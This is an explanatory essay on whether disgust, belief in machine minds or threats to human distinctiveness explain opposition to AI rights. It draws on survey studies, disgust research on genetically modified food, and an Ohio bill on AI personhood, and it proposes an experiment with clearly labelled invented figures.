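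In the latest wave, from late 2024, 66% of a nationally representative sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). The boundary view can explain this support, since a ban would prevent machines from becoming more like people. But someone who cares about AI welfare could also support the ban, to prevent the creation of beings that might suffer. In 2021, support was slightly higher for bans on AI-enhanced humans (63%) and robot-human hybrids (65%), according to Pauketat and colleagues. Nobody doubts that an enhanced human can feel, so disbelief in machine feeling cannot explain those answers, though fear of what enhanced humans would do to everyone else might.

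The 2024 wave included a second sample of 1,510 people from Prolific, the recruitment website. They expressed less moral concern for AI than the representative sample, and adjusting for demographics did not remove the difference. They were also less religious: 36% were atheist, agnostic or had no religion, compared with 22% of the representative sample. A study of sanctity concerns that recruits through Prolific may therefore include too few of the people whose opposition it is meant to explain.

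### Unnaturalness as a predictor across 100 cases

Eriksson and colleagues analysed answers from 589 people recruited through Prolific. They wrote descriptions of 100 ways to use or treat AI, half personal and half involving organizations. Each participant saw 12 descriptions from one half, so about 70 people judged each description. Participants first ticked which of five qualities applied: the act is risky, creates benefit, is dishonest, is unnatural or reduces accountability. They then rated how acceptable the act was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

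The table gives average acceptability for some of the cases most relevant to robot rights, romance and merging with machines, along with the share of participants who ticked two of the qualities.

| Use or treatment of AI | Acceptability | Unnatural | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant | 6.01 | 19% | 60% |
| Shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing | 5.24 | 38% | 39% |
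| Deleting an AI companion that expresses feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 | 54% | 17% |
| Merging with AI to regain lost physical abilities | 4.36 | 44% | 63% |
| Treating an AI with human-like intelligence as property | 3.65 | 38% | 52% |
| Being consistently rude to a voice assistant | 2.82 | 45% | 8% |
| Merging with AI to enhance one's cognition | 2.70 | 64% | 28% |
| Romance with an AI through voice or text | 2.11 | 91% | 23% |
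| Sex with an AI robot | 1.99 | 94% | 23% |
| Romance with an AI robot | 1.89 | 97% | 11% |
| Merging a pet with AI to make it more intelligent | 1.77 | 87% | 10% |

To test how well the qualities predict acceptability, Eriksson and colleagues fitted a regression to 99 of the 100 cases, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for every case. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variance in average acceptability, compared with 69.6% when the model included only risk and benefit, so the other three qualities clearly improve the predictions. These percentages are for averages across dozens of people, which are much easier to predict than one person's opinion.

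Unnaturalness predicted lower acceptability in all three areas analysed separately. Its coefficient was −1.59 for personal uses, −2.62 for organizational uses and −2.74 for the treatment of AI itself. With the last coefficient, a treatment that half of participants called unnatural would score about 1.4 points lower than one that nobody called unnatural, if the two matched on the other qualities. That coefficient is less certain than the others because it comes from only 20 treatments.

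The published coefficients also show how much unnaturalness matters for romance with an AI robot:

1. The regression for personal uses starts at 3.90, the prediction for a use to which no quality applies.
2. Risk lowers this by 0.44 and dishonesty by 0.30, while benefit raises it by 0.30.
3. Unnaturalness lowers it by 1.54.
4. Reduced accountability lowers it by 0.01, which leaves 1.91, almost exactly the actual rating of 1.89.

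The match is close partly because this case helped set the coefficients, but unnaturalness still lowers the prediction by far the most. Without it, the prediction would be about 3.4, still slightly unacceptable, mostly because so few people saw any benefit in the romance.

People objected to romance with a disembodied AI nearly as much as to romance with a robot, so a humanlike body can't be the main source of the objection, although a chatbot that declares its love may violate the boundary in a different way. Participants mildly accepted merging with AI to restore lost abilities but rejected merging to add new ones, similar to the earlier results for brain implants.

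Participants used the word "unnatural" loosely, so it is an uncertain measure of sanctity concerns. Almost half applied it to being rude to a voice assistant, and 65% applied it to a business requiring employees to treat AI systems with courtesy. Courtesy raises the status of machines but rudeness hardly does, so "unnatural" cannot mean only that an act blurs the line between human and machine. Some participants may have meant "odd". Those with more experience of a particular use tended to find it less unnatural, which is consistent with the word partly measuring unfamiliarity. Unnaturalness was also negatively correlated with benefit (r = −.62).

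Another possibility is that people decide an act is unacceptable and then call it unnatural. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by averaging the views of people who found each case acceptable with those of people who found it unacceptable, so that neither group dominated the ratings. The five qualities then explained 46.6% of the variance in acceptability, about half as much as before but still a lot. But the survey included no disgust or sanctity scale, so it can't show whether easily disgusted people give unnaturalness the most weight.

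### When an AI claims to be conscious

Eriksson and colleagues see a paradox in the ratings at the top of the table. People think they should thank an AI assistant, yet they mostly accept shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to keep existing. At first glance, this looks like strong evidence that people still oppose robot rights when they grant that a machine feels.

But the description doesn't establish that the AI feels anything, because an AI can claim to be conscious without being so. A programmer could make any laptop display "I am conscious" in a few minutes. Modern chatbots learn from vast amounts of text in which humans describe their feelings, so they can produce convincing claims whether or not they feel anything. Most people who read about the shutdown probably thought the claim was false. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median member of the public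 put the chance that AI systems had subjective experience at 5%. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI is conscious can accept the shutdown and still believe that conscious machines should have rights. The AI's request may even have made some participants more suspicious, since it could be manipulative.

The regression may also be missing a factor. Its published coefficients give a predicted acceptability of about 4.3 for the shutdown, almost a full point below the actual rating, and about 4.2 for deleting the companion, compared with an actual 4.75. None of the five qualities covers whether anyone gets hurt, so disbelief in the AI's feelings could explain why participants were more tolerant than predicted. A desire to keep humans in control could also explain it.

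Accepting a shutdown is weak evidence about views on rights for other reasons too. An organization can restart a computer, so a shutdown need not be a death. Many people who would never torment a dog also accept putting one down painlessly, so accepting a death does not imply accepting suffering. Participants were less comfortable with treating an AI of human-like intelligence as property, which they rated slightly unacceptable, than with shutting down the AI that claimed to be conscious. They may have thought that treating an AI as property to be "discarded at will" implies contempt, whereas a shutdown could have a good reason.

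Thanking an assistant takes no effort and reflects on the person doing it, which helps explain the courtesy. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* points to evidence that people often avoid harming AIs even when they don't believe the AIs are sentient, and that many explain this by saying that harm is "just wrong" or shows bad character. It also raises the question of why people are more open to AI sentience in the abstract than in concrete scenarios. That difference could explain why most of the public supports respect for sentient AIs in general but accepts the deletion of a particular AI that says it has feelings.

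It would have been useful to ask participants afterwards how likely they thought it was that the AI really was conscious. If those who thought it likely accepted the shutdown as readily as everyone else, that would count against the mind-belief view.

### When AI is stipulated to be beneficial

Researchers have also tested whether people still oppose AI when asked to assume that it is beneficial. Someone who rejects AI for practical reasons should then change their mind. People show consequence insensitivity when they say they would still oppose something even if it proved safe and beneficial, and psychologists usually treat this as a sign of moral conviction.

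*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports four studies of such opposition. The first found as much moral language in American news headlines about AI from 2018 to 2024 as in headlines about vaccines and genetically modified organisms. The second and third asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed each use, and most of these opponents were consequence insensitive, meaning that their opposition did not depend on risks and benefits. Most also said that the use would be wrong in any quantity and everywhere. An earlier version of the paper covered four uses, and most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of them: AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI.

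A majority of opponents can still be a small part of the public. If 6% of people oppose a use and just over half of them would never change their minds, committed opponents make up about 3% of the population. If 44% opposed it, the same proportion would be at least 22% of the population.

A single underlying factor also fitted people's attitudes to the different uses better than a set of separate concerns did. For instance, someone who disapproved of AI art was more likely to disapprove of AI companions, even though the two share few practical risks. The researchers interpret this as a general moral sentiment about AI, but a dislike of technology companies or a tendency to answer every question negatively could produce the same pattern. Whatever the factor is, it seems to influence behaviour. In the fourth study, people returned 75 or 573 days later for a task in which using AI could benefit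 them, and each standard deviation increase in earlier moralization predicted 42% less use.

The opponents typically gave practical reasons, so surveys that ask for reasons may miss purity concerns. But people can hold a firm moral position because of practical worries, such as the belief that companies will always misuse AI. None of this identifies disgust as the source of the opposition. An abstract of the work mentions individual differences that predict opposition to particular uses, but does not name disgust sensitivity or sanctity among them.

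Opposition to AI sometimes weakens when people suppose that it works well. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* discusses a working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley, who asked 2,357 Americans about automating 940 occupations. Given what AI could do at the time, respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations. That rose to 58% when the researchers described an AI that outperformed humans at lower cost. For about 12% of occupations, including caregiving and spiritual leadership, people still found automation morally repugnant. Most, but not all, resistance to AI at work therefore seems to depend on how well it performs.

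If AI companions make their users happy, that is a reason to allow them, but not a reason to think they have interests of their own. Someone could reject AI companions however much good they did and still support rights for any companion that could suffer. When people oppose using AI regardless of its consequences, that is therefore only weak evidence that they would oppose robot rights even if robots could feel.

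### Genetically modified food and the step to disgust

The argument that disgust causes opposition that is insensitive to consequences draws heavily on research on genetically modified food. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed Americans and found that 64% opposed such food. Of those opponents, 71% were classed as absolutists because they agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how minor the risks. The AI studies apply nearly the same test, and Yoel Inbar worked on both the food and AI research.

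Scott and colleagues found that absolutists, who opposed genetically modified food unconditionally, were more easily disgusted in general than other people and more disgusted when they imagined someone eating the food. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions after the researchers controlled for the food's perceived risks and benefits. This is better evidence than anything available for AI, because it links unconditional opposition to both trait disgust and disgust at the thing itself.

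Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) challenged this conclusion in *What Lies Beneath?*, arguing that fear explains absolutist opposition to genetically modified food and other new technologies better than disgust does. The two emotions are easy to confuse in a questionnaire. A person who fears that modified tomatoes will poison her children may well call the tomatoes disgusting, and researchers who don't measure her fear will attribute her opposition to disgust.

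Royzman and his colleagues later questioned whether the opposition is absolute. Suppose researchers ask a man to imagine that the food carries only minor risks. He may think that nobody could know this, since experts have been wrong before, and agree that it should be prohibited regardless. He is worried about a risk he was told to ignore, but his answer makes him appear not to care about consequences. Similarly, in surveys about AI, people who believe it is dangerous may be unable to imagine that it is safe, and people who doubt that machines feel may not really accept that one does.

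People can also be insensitive to consequences without feeling disgust. Most people would oppose slavery even if it made everyone else richer, because they believe that slaves have rights. An advocate of robot rights would also be an absolutist if they thought it wrong to torture a sentient machine whatever the benefits. The test identifies people who treat a question as a matter of principle, but the principle could be about purity, fairness, freedom or almost anything else.

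Disgust is also an unusually plausible explanation for opposition to foods, because people eat them, and this reason doesn't apply to robots. The role of disgust is disputed even for food, so it would be rash to assume that disgust explains unconditional opposition to AI without measuring it.

### The Ohio bill on AI personhood and marriage

Lawmakers have started to reject robot rights in advance. In September 2025, Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican in the Ohio House of Representatives, introduced House Bill 469, which would classify AI systems as "nonsentient entities" under state law and prohibit anyone from granting them legal personhood. It would also prevent an AI from being the spouse of a human or another AI. The House sent the bill to its Technology and Innovation Committee, and Ohio does not appear to have enacted it.

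The first part looks like the mind-belief view written into law, because it denies that machines feel and then denies them rights. But it would also apply to future systems, whatever scientists learned about them. A legislator who opposed AI personhood only because today's systems feel nothing could have included an exception for systems that turn out to be sentient.

The marriage clause seems meant to protect a human institution rather than to deny that machines feel. If the law already treats an AI as a nonsentient thing with no legal personality, a ban on marrying one adds little. Someone might still want the ban because they regard marriage as sacred, or simply to prevent legal confusion. Claggett said he was less worried about weddings with robots than about AI systems acquiring a spouse's legal powers, such as making decisions about a person's money or medical care. The ban would also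 fit with other parts of the bill, which would keep owners and developers responsible for harm their systems cause. Concerns about control and liability could therefore explain most of the text without any appeal to sanctity.

Laws that other states have passed make the mind-belief view harder to apply. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 prohibited legal personhood for AI, nonhuman animals and parts of the natural environment. Hardly anyone doubts that dogs feel pain, so the legislators can't have based the whole list on a lack of feeling. They probably wanted to stop courts from treating anything other than humans and human organizations as legal persons. Both states still have laws against animal cruelty, so a legislator who voted against personhood for AI might also accept a narrower law against making a sentient machine suffer.

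### An experiment on feeling, form and disgust

A decisive study would vary whether a machine has feelings and whether it looks human, and would measure how easily each participant feels disgust. Participants would complete a disgust scale and the sanctity items at least a week before the main session, so that reading about robots could not affect their answers. They would then read about one of four machines, chosen at random: a humanlike robot or a plain industrial arm, each with or without feelings. Depending on the version, they would read that several independent research teams had found strong evidence either that the machine suffers when someone damages it or that it feels nothing.

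Everyone would then rate how strongly they oppose a law that, for the machine's own sake, forbids owners to damage it for fun. This right makes sense for all four machines, unlike a right to vote.

The invented figures below show average opposition under each explanation, on a scale from 1 to 7. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above average disgust sensitivity.

| Machine | Mind-belief view: low / high | Boundary view: low / high | Distinctiveness threat: low / high |
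|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, feels nothing | 5.5 / 5.5 | 4.0 / 4.5 | 4.0 / 4.0 |
| Humanlike, feels nothing | 5.5 / 5.5 | 4.5 / 6.0 | 5.5 / 5.5 |
| Plain, feels | 2.5 / 2.5 | 4.0 / 4.5 | 4.0 / 4.0 |
| Humanlike, feels | 2.5 / 2.5 | 4.5 / 6.0 | 5.5 / 5.5 |

On the mind-belief view, feeling lowers opposition by three points for everybody, and neither the machine's appearance nor disgust sensitivity matters. On the boundary view, feeling makes no difference. Easily disgusted people are more opposed, by half a point for the plain arm and 1.5 points for the humanlike robot. If feeling made a machine a worse violation of the boundary, the figures in the bottom two rows would be higher. On the threat view, people oppose rights for humanlike robots more, but disgust sensitivity doesn't help predict who opposes them.

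Researchers could estimate all of these patterns with one regression:

opposition = a + b₁F + b₂H + b₃D + b₄(F × D) + b₅(H × D) + error.

F is 1 if the machine feels and 0 otherwise, H is 1 if it looks human and 0 otherwise, and D is disgust sensitivity in standard deviations from the average. The mind-belief view predicts only a large negative b₁. In the invented figures for the boundary view, b₂ is 1, b₃ is 0.25 and b₅ is 0.5, so the slope for disgust is 0.25 for the plain arm and 0.75 for the humanlike robot.

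Real answers will probably be a mixture. Granting that robots can feel might lower opposition by three points among people low in disgust sensitivity but by only 1.5 among people high in it. b₄ would then be positive (0.75), meaning that beliefs about feeling affect opposition in nearly everyone, but less in people who are easily disgusted.

This interpretation depends on participants accepting what they read. People might believe that a humanlike robot suffers but not that an industrial arm does, and the robot's appearance would then affect opposition by changing what people believe about its feelings. The researchers should therefore ask participants how likely it is that the machine feels, and use pilot studies to adjust the descriptions until the answers are similar for both machines. If easily disgusted people still found the evidence less convincing, that would suggest that disgust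 contributes to the disbelief, which would be an important result in itself.

The robot should not look injured, unlike the androids with open skulls in MacDorman and Entezari's study. Measuring fear as well as disgust would address Royzman and colleagues' objection. The questionnaire should also measure perceived threat to human uniqueness, because easily disgusted people may feel more threatened.

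The number of participants needed depends on how strongly disgust matters. If answers in each group had a standard deviation of 1.7, about 360 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.5 between the boundary view's two slopes. But in Liuzza and colleagues' study, the slopes for purity and harm differed by only about 0.06 standard deviations, and detecting a difference that small between two groups would take roughly 8,700 people.
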